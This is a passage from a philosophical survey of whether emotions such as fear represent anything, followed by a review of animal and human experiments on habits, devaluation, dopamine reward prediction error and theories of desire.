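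If James is right, the woman is afraid of the dog only in the sense that seeing it caused the changes she feels. Her feeling could be inaccurate about her heart, but it couldn't be inaccurate about the dog. Whiting holds a similar modern view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks fear of the ice on a path combines a feeling that has no object with a thought about the ice.

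James's thought experiment of subtracting bodily feelings from fear shows at most that fear requires those feelings. If we instead keep the pounding heart and trembling but remove any sense of threat, the remaining feelings could be caused by too much coffee.

Anthony Kenny developed a related objection in a 1963 book, using the notion of a formal object. The particular object of the woman's fear is the dog. The formal object of fear is danger, the property she implicitly attributes to the dog in fearing it. Her fear is appropriate only if the dog is dangerous, so she can justify it by mentioning the dog's growl. Nobody can justify the taste of chocolate in this way. Kenny and others concluded that emotions cannot be mere feelings and must be, or at least involve, evaluations.

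The words "or at least involve" allow Hume a reply. The psychologist Magda Arnold proposed in 1960 that an evaluation, which she called an appraisal, *causes* each emotion. We become afraid when we appraise something as bad, not yet present and hard to avoid. If the appraisal is only a cause of the fear, a Humean can say that the appraisal, not the fear, was mistaken. Kenny's argument shows that we cannot explain fear of a dog without mentioning an evaluation, but not that the evaluation is part of the fear.

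### Fear as a judgement or a perception

Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold that emotions are judgements. On this view, to fear a dog is to judge that it is dangerous. The fear then has an object, a content and an accuracy condition, as a belief does.

The usual objection to the view that emotions are judgements is that someone can judge a dog dangerous without feeling anything or being moved to act, as when she reads about a dog in another country. Solomon answered that the judgements that make up emotions include desires, so that fear includes a desire to flee. Nussbaum thinks these judgements are dynamic enough to contain the turmoil of an emotion. According to the encyclopedia, these replies stretch the word "judgement" until the theory is trivially true. This seems right, because if a judgement can include a desire and a pounding heart, we learn very little about fear by hearing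 that it is a judgement.

Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring compare emotions to perceptions instead. They think a feared dog appears dangerous, much as Oddie thinks a desired thing appears good. The woman's fear is accurate if the dog is dangerous and inaccurate if it is not. Tappolet (2016) develops this theory against its main rivals in *Emotion and Perception*. She finds, among other similarities, that emotions and perceptions both arise automatically and both give us reasons for belief. Seeing a blue cup is a reason to think it is blue, and being afraid of a dog is a reason to think it is dangerous.

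One difficulty for the view that emotions are perceptions of value is that sight and hearing each present things in a particular way, and it is unclear what way of perceiving could belong to emotion. Whiting argues in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?* that neither the five senses nor feeling can supply one. Another difficulty is that emotions feel like responses. A man's anger at an insult feels like a reaction to it rather than a way of noticing it.

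In *Honing the haptics of the heart*, Yip (2026) defends the perceptual theory against the second objection by modelling emotion on touch. The comparison is helpful because a person who runs her hand along a wall feels her own skin as well as the wall. But a person can discover a wall by touch alone, whereas the woman must see, hear or think of the dog before she can be afraid of it.

### Functions and readiness to act

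In a 2004 book, Jesse Prinz kept James's idea that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes but argued that they also represent things such as danger and loss. He relied on a theory that a mental state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He thought that the feeling of a racing heart has the function of occurring in response to danger, and so represents danger. If a harmless dog causes the feeling, it misrepresents the situation as dangerous.

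Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, objects that this theory makes it arbitrary which feeling goes with which value. On this theory, a calm, warm glow would have represented danger if it had had the function that the feeling of fear has. Prinz could reply that the pairing is not arbitrary, because the bodily changes in fear prepare us to run. But then fear suits danger because of what it prepares us to do, not because of how it feels.

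In a 2018 paper with Shargel, Prinz gave up the claim that fear represents danger and proposed instead that it presents a situation as something to escape, together with an impulse to get away. Such a state resembles an order to leave a building, which may be pointless if the building is safe but is not inaccurate.

Other theories start from action. Nico Frijda held that emotions are tendencies to act that take priority over whatever else a person is doing. The woman's fear interrupts her errand, shuts out information irrelevant to escape and prepares her body to move. This readiness has a goal, but nothing in Frijda's description so far makes it accurate or inaccurate.

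Scarantino, in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, argues that theories based on judgement or perception have failed to explain how emotions move us to act. For him, fear is the state that *causes* readiness to act. It makes various behaviours more likely, such as running, hiding and crossing the road, and it need not involve any feeling. Like Prinz in 2004, he bases an accuracy condition on the emotion's function. Fear has the function of causing avoidance when there is danger, so it represents danger.

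Theories of this kind suit fear and anger best. Grief seems to reduce a person's readiness to do anything, and regret concerns a past she cannot change.

### Fear as an evaluative attitude

If no dog is loose, believing that one is loose is a mistake, but imagining it is not. Adding truth to the content would not remove this difference, because a person can also imagine that it is *true* that a dog is loose. A belief is answerable to the facts because of the attitude of believing, which includes relying on the content in reasoning and responding to evidence about it.

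Deonna and Teroni (2022) apply this idea to emotions in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*. When the woman is afraid of the dog, her sight or hearing represents it, but neither that perception nor her fear need represent it as dangerous. Her fear is a way of engaging with the dog, in which she keeps her attention on it and thinks about how to avoid it. Because fear is this attitude, it is correct if and only if the dog is a threat. In *Emotions as Attitudes*, they had explained such attitudes as felt bodily stances.

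One objection to treating the attitudes simply as tendencies to behave in certain ways is that a frightened person may attack a dog, just as an angry person may. Deonna and Teroni reply that the frightened person attacks as a last means of getting away from the dog, whereas hostility organizes the whole episode of anger.

A more serious worry is that avoidance looks like a kind of motivation. If so, the woman's fear would have a goal but, like a desire on the standard view, could not be correct or incorrect. Deonna and Teroni reply that fear also responds to evidence of danger. The woman's fear might grow when the dog growls and fade when she notices its muzzle. They accept that psychologists could prove them wrong. If people's hostility turned out to respond to offences in a few cultures and to strategic advantage in others, we could not say that anger is a response to offences.

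Rossi and Tappolet pose a dilemma for this theory in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?* (2019). They argue that if a "correct" fear is one that matches the danger, the theory probably reduces to the perceptual one. If a correct fear is one that a person ought to have or has reason to have, they say, the theory cannot explain why danger should settle whether the fear is correct. The comparison with belief is a fair answer to the first objection, since a belief can match the facts without being a perception, but the second is harder to answer.

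Applied to the woman's fear, the theories compare as follows.

| Theory | Is the dog the object? | Does the content include danger? | Can the fear be wrong about the dog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of bodily change (James) | Only as the cause | No | No |
| Judgement (Solomon, Nussbaum) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perception of value (Tappolet, Döring) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bodily feeling with a function (Prinz in 2004) | Through the perception that set it off | Yes | Yes |
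| Evaluative attitude (Deonna and Teroni) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Readiness to act (Frijda) | Yes | No, only getting away | Not for this reason alone |
| Cause of readiness, with a function (Scarantino) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hume's claim conflicts with every "yes" in the last column, including Deonna and Teroni's. If Deonna and Teroni are right, fear can be wrong about the dog, so it represents in the strict sense even though its content doesn't include danger.

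### Looking for a representation of danger

One side of the dispute over content says that the woman represents the dog as dangerous, and the other says that she represents it in a danger-related way. Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, argues that this is more than a difference in wording, but that the usual arguments do not settle who is right. Deonna and Teroni point out that believing something does not require representing it as true. Their opponents can agree, because they analyse fearing the dog as a different state, such as perceiving that the dog is dangerous. Danger appears only in that analysis, and they do not claim that to fear a dog is to fear *that it is dangerous*.

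Grzankowski proposes looking for evidence instead. He describes desert ants that keep a running total of their distance and direction from the nest. If an ant is moved off its path, it walks to where the nest should be and then searches in widening loops until it finds the nest. He thinks we can explain this only if something in the ant stands in for the nest and the ant can use it when the nest is absent. By contrast, a gear in a watch moves with the minute hand, has the function of doing so and can come loose, but does not represent where the hand is.

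If emotions represent values, there should be a similar stand-in for danger that various mental processes can use even when nothing dangerous is present. Grzankowski does not say which theory such experiments would favour. His gear example also casts doubt on the functional theories of Prinz and Scarantino, because the gear has a function and can fail to perform it, and those theories require little more for representation.

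Even a successful experiment might not settle the dispute. Deonna and Teroni allow that an emotion may be a reaction to a value that the person has already represented in some other way. Psychologists would therefore have to show that the representation of danger is part of the fear, and not part of an appraisal that causes it. They would have to show the same thing to refute a Humean.

### Fear without a belief in danger

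The paper *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* describes Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child and is still afraid of dogs, even Fido, a puppy she knows is harmless. Philosophers call an emotion "recalcitrant" when it persists despite conflicting with the person's judgement.

On the judgement theory, Jane has contradictory beliefs about Fido. Nussbaum accepts this, but Bennett Helm and others reply that this is the wrong kind of irrationality. Jane is not confused about whether puppies are dangerous, and she would not warn anyone else about Fido. The perceptual theory, by contrast, has trouble explaining why Jane is irrational at all. *Navigating recalcitrant emotions* points out that there is nothing wrong with knowing that two lines are equal while they look unequal, but there seems to be something wrong with fearing a rollercoaster that one considers safe. Helm suggests that emotions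 differ from illusions because they move us to act, so Jane in a way goes along with the appearance she rejects.

Two defences of the perceptual theory address this. *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion* argues that we can assess even ordinary sensory experiences for rationality, though only derivatively, and that the same is true of emotions. Yip's more informative defence is that our emotions come to answer to reasons because we learn as children to see situations in new ways and to regulate our emotions together with the people around us. It would follow that a toddler's fear of a puppy may be merely inaccurate, while an adult's may also be irrational, which is roughly how we treat them.

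Jane is also a problem for Hume. He blames an unreasonable fear on a false supposition, but she has no false belief about Fido. *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions* describes an explanation by Paul Griffiths that a Humean could use. Griffiths thinks emotions such as fear can come from a separate system that does not depend on a person's beliefs. If this system alone classes Fido as a danger, Jane will have the symptoms of fear while sincerely denying that he is dangerous. The Humean can then say that the system has misclassified Fido and that Jane's fear is only the result of this error.

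Treating the misclassification as a separate cause of the fear keeps the mistake out of the fear itself, but makes Hume's view harder to test. When a false belief causes fear, we can often correct the belief and see the fear go away. But if the misclassification starts and stops when the fear does, we have little reason to count it as a separate cause.

### Moods, animals and infants

A man may wake up anxious without being anxious about anything. James's theory easily explains this, because a bodily feeling doesn't need an object outside the body. The other theories need an account of what the man's anxiety presents as dangerous. According to the encyclopedia, Peter Goldie thought moods take the whole world as their object, while Carolyn Price thinks they have generic objects but "watch out" for particular ones.

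Goldie's proposal makes it hard to say when the anxiety would be accurate, since the world always contains some dangers and many safe things. Price's proposal fits the fact that an anxious man is quicker than usual to be frightened by a passing dog. But being ready to find something dangerous is not the same as finding it dangerous, so his mood may have no accuracy condition until he fixes on the dog. Some writers separate moods from emotions. If they are right, moods are no objection to theories of emotion. But moods are still passions in Hume's sense, and his claim is most plausible for them.

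Animals and infants are a problem mainly for the judgement theory, since they arguably cannot assent to propositions. Nussbaum replies that her judgements include ways of accepting how things seem that do not require language. Tappolet avoids the problem by holding that perceiving something as dangerous requires no concept of danger. But as with Oddie's cat, we need a reason to think that a barking dog seems dangerous to an infant, beyond the fact that the infant cries and pulls away. Frijda's theory explains this behaviour without assuming that the dog seems dangerous to the infant.

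Prinz and Scarantino can say that an infant's fear misrepresents a harmless dog, because on their views fear needs only a function in order to represent. Deonna and Teroni would presumably ask whether the infant's fear responds to evidence. If a baby frightened of a vacuum cleaner calms down after seeing that it never does harm, her fear has some of the sensitivity they require.

### Why "fitting" might not mean "accurate"

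Philosophers call fear of a dangerous dog "fitting", and many take this to mean that the fear is accurate. Fittingness resembles truth in some ways. If a reliable friend tells you by mistake that a relative has died, your sadness is justified but does not fit the facts, much as a justified belief can be false. Just as a belief can be true but harmful, an emotion can be fitting even when it would be better not to have it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson point out that a sexist joke may be funny even if it is wrong to be amused by it.

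These similarities suggest a quick argument that, since fear of a harmless dog gets something wrong, it must present the dog as being some way it is not. But applause in a concert hall can be out of place without representing anything, and Grzankowski makes the same point about carrying an umbrella in the rain, which is appropriate but does not represent anything as prudent. If fear can be fitting or unfitting in the same way, a Humean can agree that fear of a harmless dog is unfitting and still deny that it is inaccurate.

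The umbrella example also raises a doubt about Deonna and Teroni's answer to the worry about motivation. People carry umbrellas in response to evidence of rain, and usually stop when the evidence changes. If responding to evidence in this way does not give carrying an umbrella an accuracy condition, then responding to evidence of danger is not enough to give fear one.

But the comparison helps the Humean less than it seems to. Carrying an umbrella is appropriate because it is useful, but a fear doesn't have to be useful to be fitting. A swimmer's fear of a shark beside him is fitting even if panic will only make things worse. So the Humean still needs a standard of fittingness that is neither accuracy nor usefulness.

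Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, considers the view that an emotion is fitting when reasons of the right kind support what it moves us to do. Fear moves us to get to safety, and a dangerous dog gives us a reason to do that, whereas a friendly one does not. Guilt moves us to make amends, and having wronged someone gives us a reason to do so. A Humean could accept this view without claiming that fear or guilt represents anything. The view has more trouble with grief, which can fit a loss even though the grieving person can do nothing about it.

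Mason rejects this as a full account, but he also rejects the view that fittingness is only accuracy. His main evidence is that a fitting emotion must be proportional to its object. He imagines Tony, whose fear accurately represents something as mildly dangerous but absorbs all his attention and gives him an overwhelming urge to get away. His fear seems too strong to be fitting. He also describes Sophie, who commits a minor faux pas and says she can never show her face there again. When we tell her it wasn't that embarrassing, we are partly criticizing how much she dwells on it and what she is inclined to do. Mason concludes that an emotion is fitting only if its representation is accurate and the right kind of reasons support its motivation.

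Someone who thinks that emotions are simply representations could reply that Tony's fear is fitting and only its effects are excessive. But this reply is odd, because Tony is, by any ordinary standard, far too frightened.

D'Arms has a better reply, based on his and Jacobson's view that fear as a whole, including its feelings, attention and motivation, appraises its object as dangerous. If so, Tony's overwhelming urge to escape is part of how he appraises the threat, and his fear does exaggerate it. This reply implies that fear can be unfitting only by being inaccurate. It also implies that someone's fear can't get the danger exactly right while moving him too much, but many people would say that this happens to them.

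Mason argues against the accuracy view, but he still thinks accuracy is *part* of fittingness, so his argument only partly helps the Humean. To deny that accuracy plays any part, she has to explain the difference between fear of a dangerous dog and fear of a harmless one entirely by reasons to get away, or by the appraisal that caused the fear.

### A state that represents and motivates

Even if fear represents danger, it could still motivate action because, as Bromwich argued in defending besires, the two directions of fit need not concern the same content. The woman's fear would be accurate if the dog was dangerous, and it would be satisfied if she got out of the dog's reach. Like a belief, her fear can weaken when she sees that the dog is muzzled, and like a desire, it can keep her moving when she sees that she is still within reach.

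Whether this is a problem for a two-part model of the mind depends on how fear is structured. If fear contains a representation of danger and a separate motivation to escape, we can count the representation as cognitive and the motivation as conative. Tony's case supports this analysis, since his representation is mild and his motivation is intense. So does Mason's example of Beatrice, whose guilt accurately represents a grave offence but barely moves her to make amends. In both cases the two parts vary independently, as a Humean would expect of a belief and a desire.

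A Humean could also keep the belief-desire pair and make emotions depend on it. Rainer Reisenzein has proposed that emotions arise when the mind compares new beliefs with existing beliefs and desires. If a voter wants a candidate to win but expects her to lose, news of a victory produces both surprise and pleasure, which combine into happiness. On this account, the emotion signals the state of the voter's beliefs and desires, and the desire comes before the emotion. That order is plausible for elections but less plausible for James's example of a dark shape moving in the woods, where we catch our breath before we have any clear idea of danger. The account would fit this example better if we already had a standing desire for safety.

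Other theories do not divide fear into parts. Helm holds that to feel that something deserves attention and action is already to be moved by it. D'Arms and Jacobson also treat the motivation as part of the appraisal. If either view is right, fear is neither purely cognitive nor purely conative, so not every mental state is one or the other. Hume would be wrong about fear, because a single passion would both move the woman and misrepresent the dog.

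The Humean theory of motivation could be consistent with this. A Humean could count the woman's fear as a desire to get away that also happens to represent danger, and combine it with her belief that crossing the road will take her out of the dog's reach. But the theory requires that neither state entail the other. On Helm's view, she could not lose the motivation and still feel the same fear, although she could calmly believe that the dog was dangerous.

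## Goals in animal behaviour and the brain

Humeans hold that belief and desire are distinct, so an agent could lose one and keep the other. Philosophers usually defend this with imagined cases. Psychologists have done something similar in experiments on rats, by changing how much a rat wants a food without changing what it has learned about how to get it.

### The devaluation test

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to want the food and expect pressing to produce it. A simpler possible explanation is that each time food follows a press, it strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rat would then press whenever it saw the lever, whether or not it expected food. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour a habit.

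In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell goal-directed action from habit. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and got a second kind for free. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters made some rats ill after they ate the earned food and others ill after they ate the free food, so that each group turned against that food. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing no longer produced anything. The rats that had turned against the earned food pressed significantly less than the others.

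Illness alone can't explain this result, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, because no food came. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad to eat. Their pressing was therefore goal-directed, meaning that it depended both on what they expected it to produce and on how much they currently wanted that outcome.

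Adams showed in 1982 that this can change with practice. He gave one group of rats 100 rewarded presses and another 500, then turned some rats in each group against the food. These rats pressed less than those that still liked the food if they had had less training, but just as much if they had had more. According to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, later animal experiments have not always repeated this result.

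The usual interpretation is that the rats with more training had formed a habit. Adams suggested instead that with long experience a rat might stop representing the look and taste of the food and represent only something pleasant. It would still be pursuing an outcome, but would represent it too vaguely for its dislike of this particular food to matter. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats long training with two foods. Rats that could choose between two levers, one for each food, stayed sensitive to devaluation. Rats that worked for one food and got the other free did not, although they had received about as much of each. Long contact with a food is therefore not enough to make lever pressing inflexible, and whether the animal has a choice seems to matter.

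If the usual interpretation is right, the overtrained rat is disposed to produce food it no longer wants. On the simplest action-based theory of desire, wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, so the theory wrongly implies that the rat wants the food. The version that includes beliefs about means can avoid this mistake, because the rat's pressing no longer depends on what it expects pressing to produce.

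### Looking for habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that long training also makes people insensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five experiments that failed to find this effect. The last two were attempts to repeat Tricomi's study.

| What people did | How an outcome lost its value | Amounts of training compared |
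|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks to either wrist | The experimenter disconnected one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Pressed pedals to avoid a loud noise in either ear | The experimenter removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressed keys to win pictures of coins | Some coins began to cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms or corn chips (New York) | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | One day or three days |
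| Pressed keys for M&Ms or popcorn (Amsterdam) | The same | One day or three days |

In every experiment, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the first, they cut their responses by 74 percent on the side where the shock was gone and by only 2 percent on the other. But longer training made no reliable difference. In New York, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times on average during training and the one-day group about 1,900 times, but the two groups were equally sensitive to devaluation.

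De Wit and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these failures. The training may have been too short, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit. The participants may also have formed habits but overridden them.

Two other teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also repeated Tricomi's study and found no effect of training. But most people in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill of a snack. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

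Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest instead that these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it straight away, so they might have been saving it for later. To avoid this problem, the researchers had 107 students work for money and then turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Again, three days of training produced no more habits than one. This time 71 of the students clearly adjusted their behaviour, and most of the other 36 adjusted it somewhat. Those 36 also rated the devalued reward higher than the rest did. In Pool's and Gera's data, too, people whose liking for the snack fell less changed their pressing less. These correlations were weak (about 0.2 and 0.28), so lingering desire probably explains only some of the apparent habits.

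Habits are easier to find when people have to hurry. Hardwick and colleagues taught people which response to make to each of four signals, and then switched two of the responses. People with more training made the old response more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with devaluation after six days and 1,440 trials of training. When people had to switch responses, the old response became about 28 percentage points less common as the time to prepare rose from under half a second to over 1.1 seconds.

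In the devaluation test, people with more time responded less often for the unwanted outcome only relative to how often they responded for the outcome they still wanted, not in absolute terms. The experiments had no group with short training, so they can't show that practice caused the slips. Another difficulty is that people's knowledge of which signal led to which outcome fell from 93 to 79 percent correct over the training. Those who knew less tended to distinguish less between the two outcomes, though this was statistically clear only after the researchers excluded two people who had not followed the instructions.

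Someone may keep responding after devaluation because she still wants the outcome, because she has forgotten which response produces it, or because she has a habit. Only habit is an exception to belief-desire explanation. Some evidence suggests that long training can produce habits in people too. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone app game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation.

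### Reward prediction error

A theory of habit needs to explain how a reward can change what an animal does later. On the leading account, the animal learns from the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward it got. Let s be the situation it is in and s′ the situation that comes next. V(s) is the total reward it predicts from s onwards, and r is the reward it gets in moving to s′. The reward prediction error is

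d = r + gV(s′) − V(s),

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Setting g to 1 makes all rewards count equally. After each step, the animal adds a fraction of d to V(s), so its prediction rises when things go better than expected and falls when they go worse.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and is always followed by a reward of 1. The animal expects no reward before the light comes on and no further reward after the first. If the fraction is 0.1, the first reward raises V(light) from 0 to 0.1, the second raises it to 0.19, and later rewards gradually bring it closer to 1.

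| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the reward is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, V(light) = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning, V(light) = 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, reward omitted | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that certain brain cells in monkeys, which release the chemical dopamine, signal this error. At first the cells fired in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their activity dropped when it was due. According to the British Neuroscience Association's website, Dayan saw that this pattern matched a quantity artificial intelligence researchers already used.

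Prediction errors can explain why an overtrained rat keeps pressing. Suppose V(lever) has reached 1 and the food then makes the rat ill while it is away from the lever. V(lever) stays at 1, because it changes only after something happens at the lever. During the test it falls as presses go unrewarded, but it falls in the same way for a rat that still likes the food. A rat that learned only in this way would never pass the devaluation test. Adams's rats with 100 presses did pass, so they must also have stored which food the lever produced.

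Researchers call learning with such a record "model-based" and learning without it "model-free". Evidence is mixed on whether this distinction matches the one between goal-directed behaviour and habit in people. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning in another task were also more sensitive to devaluation, while model-free learning was unrelated to sensitivity. In the phone-app study, goal-directed behaviour correlated positively with model-free learning and was unrelated to model-based learning.

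The formula also gives V and r different roles. If V(light) is 1 and no reward comes, the animal has made a false prediction. But it is a prediction about how much reward is coming, so V(light) resembles a belief more than a desire. The formula includes no test of whether r was worth having. This fits Hume's view that reasoning corrects our expectations but not our basic likes and dislikes, but it isn't evidence for that view, because the formula takes the rewards as given. In real animals, other processes can change what counts as a reward, as illness did for the rats.

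### Challenges to the dopamine theory

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice did not learn more in a given time when a signal and a reward were paired more often. If animals learn from each pairing, more pairings should normally produce more learning. Thirsty mice heard a short tone before getting sugar water, with about 60 seconds between trials in one group and 600 in the other. The first group needed an average of 94 pairings before licking at the tone, while the second needed only about 9, so the two groups took about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after about 36 pairings in the first group and 4 in the second.

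Burke and colleagues explain this with a theory on which animals learn backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal works out whether a particular signal tends to come before it. On this theory, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarizes it, dopamine signals that one event causes another, not that a prediction was wrong. A defender of prediction errors could fit the results by letting the fraction of d that an animal adds to V grow with the time between rewards, but the standard theory gives no reason to expect this growth.

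Qian and colleagues defend the older view with evidence about extra rewards. If an animal has learned that a signal predicts a reward, giving it more rewards without the signal weakens what it has learned. They found that this weakening is smaller when a different signal announces the extra rewards, which makes sense if animals learn from surprises. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may treat the two signals as alike, so that every reward still seems to follow a signal of the same general kind. Both sides can explain this result, so it doesn't settle the question. They agree that dopamine helps animals learn what leads to reward, which is the claim that matters most for theories of desire.

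### Liking without wanting

Some philosophers think that pleasure, not action, is essential to desire. On the simplest pleasure-based theory, to desire p is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that p and displeasure when it seems that not-p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Morillo and Galen Strawson came to theories of this kind for different reasons.

Drawing on neuroscience, Morillo identified episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Since these events, together with beliefs, also start our actions, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

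A 1998 paper by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson casts doubt on the first step. They used a toxin to destroy up to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. Such rats don't look for food or eat it, and they starve unless someone feeds them. Yet when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do, and they gaped at a bitter taste. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" a reward but not for "liking" it.

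The monkeys' dopamine cells raise another problem for Morillo. Once juice is fully expected, it no longer causes a burst of dopamine, but people usually enjoy a cup of coffee they knew was coming. Morillo could reply that the pleasure depends on a steady level of dopamine rather than on bursts, but that doesn't help with the rats, which had almost no dopamine.

Strawson's theory is harder to test in this way, because he did not identify pleasure with anything in the brain. He argued that a state can be about something only if it is connected with consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He also thought we can conceive of creatures that never act but are pleased by some things and displeased by others, and that such creatures would have desires. He could say that the rats without dopamine are a little like these creatures, since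 they want sugar but can no longer pursue it.

That description is possible, but the experiment shows only that the rats react well to sugar already on their tongues. It doesn't show that they are, as Strawson's theory requires, displeased when they have none or pleased when some is on its way. Their facial reactions might not even be conscious.

Other philosophers object that pleasure can't be the same thing as desire, because it normally results from getting what we want. But sugar seems to please the rats even though they show no sign of having wanted it, which suggests that pleasure doesn't always result from satisfying a desire.

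### Desire as a source of learning

Fred Dretske proposed that our desires determine which outcomes reward us and so shape what we learn to do. Timothy Schroeder turned this into a full theory, on which to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that strengthens whatever led to a reward. In the formula, an animal's desires would determine what contributes to r.

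Like Morillo, Schroeder looked for a single cause of the things we associate with desire, such as action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. He too found it in the reward system, but he argued that this system causes pleasure and is not identical with it. The rats without dopamine fit his view better than Morillo's. They had lost the reward system, so by his account they had lost their desire for sugar, which fits the fact that they did not seek it, even though something else could still make sugar pleasant. However, an action-based theory also implies that they had lost this desire, so we can't use these rats to choose between that theory and Schroeder's.

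Berridge and Robinson also found that rats without dopamine came to dislike a sweet taste after it made them ill. So animals can learn new dislikes without the system that Schroeder identifies with desire. He can answer that learning to dislike a taste is different from learning which actions lead to reward. Berridge and Robinson's claim that dopamine mainly makes rewards attractive, and that learning doesn't depend on it, is a bigger problem for his theory. If they are right, Schroeder has identified the right part of the brain but is wrong about its most important function. The new theory about backward learning is less of a problem, since dopamine is still a learning signal on that theory.

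One advantage of Schroeder's theory is that it explains why a desire can stay equally strong while its effects vary. A parent may do more for her child when she is wide awake than when she is sleepy, and may be more upset by the thought of a dog bite than by the thought of chickenpox, even if she thinks them equally harmful. Her desire for the child's welfare does not seem to change in strength each time. Schroeder can say that the desire's contribution to learning stays the same, while tiredness and familiarity affect what she does and feels.

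The theory also implies that a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or feel anything, provided that representations of sunshine drove its learning. Many people find this absurd. Schroeder has to reply that desire is a natural kind, like water, and that science may discover that it differs from what we expected. This reply is reasonable if one system causes everything we associate with desire. But rats still like things without dopamine, so at least one part of what we associate with desire doesn't always depend on dopamine.

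### What a desire is for

None of these theories explains why a rat's desire is about food and not about something else. Ruth Millikan (1984) and David Papineau (1987) explained this by appealing to biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, a desire for water has the function of getting the animal to drink, and this makes it a desire for water. A new desire, such as wanting to see a particular film, has no evolutionary history of its own, but on Millikan's view it can get its function from older mechanisms whose function is to produce new desires.

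On this theory, the nervous tennis player's belief that he will double-fault isn't a desire, even though it makes him double-fault, because producing double faults is not its function. Habits are harder for the theory to handle. An overtrained rat's tendency to press exists because pressing used to bring food, so getting food seems to be its function too. The theory would then imply that the habit is about food, even though it persists whether or not the rat still wants any. The theory therefore needs a further condition, perhaps that a desire must work together with beliefs about how to satisfy it.

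Functions also leave some choice about what a desire is for. Past desires for sweet things led animals to eat sugar, which gave them energy, which helped them to reproduce. Any of these results could be the function, so it is unclear whether a rat that drinks water containing a calorie-free sweetener has got what it wanted. A devaluation experiment can help by showing which differences between outcomes affect what the animal does. If a rat turns against one sweet food but still works for another, it wants something more specific than sweetness. If it also works for the sweetener after learning that it provides no energy, that is some evidence that it wants the taste for its own sake. But these tests show how the animal distinguishes outcomes now, while Millikan and Papineau look to its history, so the two approaches could in principle give different answers.

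A creature that came together by chance, with a brain exactly like a rat's, would have no history, so a purely historical theory implies that it would want nothing, even if it passed every devaluation test. Millikan accepts conclusions of this kind. Someone who finds them incredible will prefer to base content on what the creature can do.

Even when a desire's function is settled, the desire can fail to perform it without misrepresenting anything. In the later paper "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995), Millikan discussed simpler signals that describe the world and direct behaviour at once. When a hen finds food, for example, she uses a single call to tell her chicks that food is here and to direct them to come and eat. The call is inaccurate if there is no food and unsuccessful if the chicks don't come. Millikan thought that such signals came before separate beliefs and desires, which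 an animal needs only if it can combine one piece of information with various goals.

If she is right, some of the simplest representations do not divide into a cognitive part and a conative part, and fear might be one of them. But the two halves of the hen's call have different contents, so the call has no single content that should both match the world and change it. Also, the half that should match the world is about where the food is, not whether food is good.

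The rats that passed Adams and Dickinson's test seem to have had separate states of the kind that Millikan thought came later. With the same knowledge about the lever, they pressed it more or less depending on how much they wanted the food. They also meet the standard that Grzankowski illustrated with desert ants, because something in them stood in for the food and guided their behaviour when it was absent. This is good evidence that a rat can have a goal with content.

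The fact that the rat presses less after the illness is not evidence that it represents its goal as good, because Oddie and a Humean would both expect this. To favour Oddie, an experiment would have to separate how good the food seems to the rat from how much the rat wants it. Berridge and Robinson separated wanting from liking, but that leaves open whether liking a taste is a way of representing it as good or just a pleasant feeling.

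## Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour

Adams and Dickinson watched rats press a lever and concluded that some of them no longer wanted the food it produced. Some philosophers think such a conclusion is true just because it makes the best sense of what the rat does. Others think it is true only if the rat has inner states with the right causes and contents.

### Interpretation or inner states

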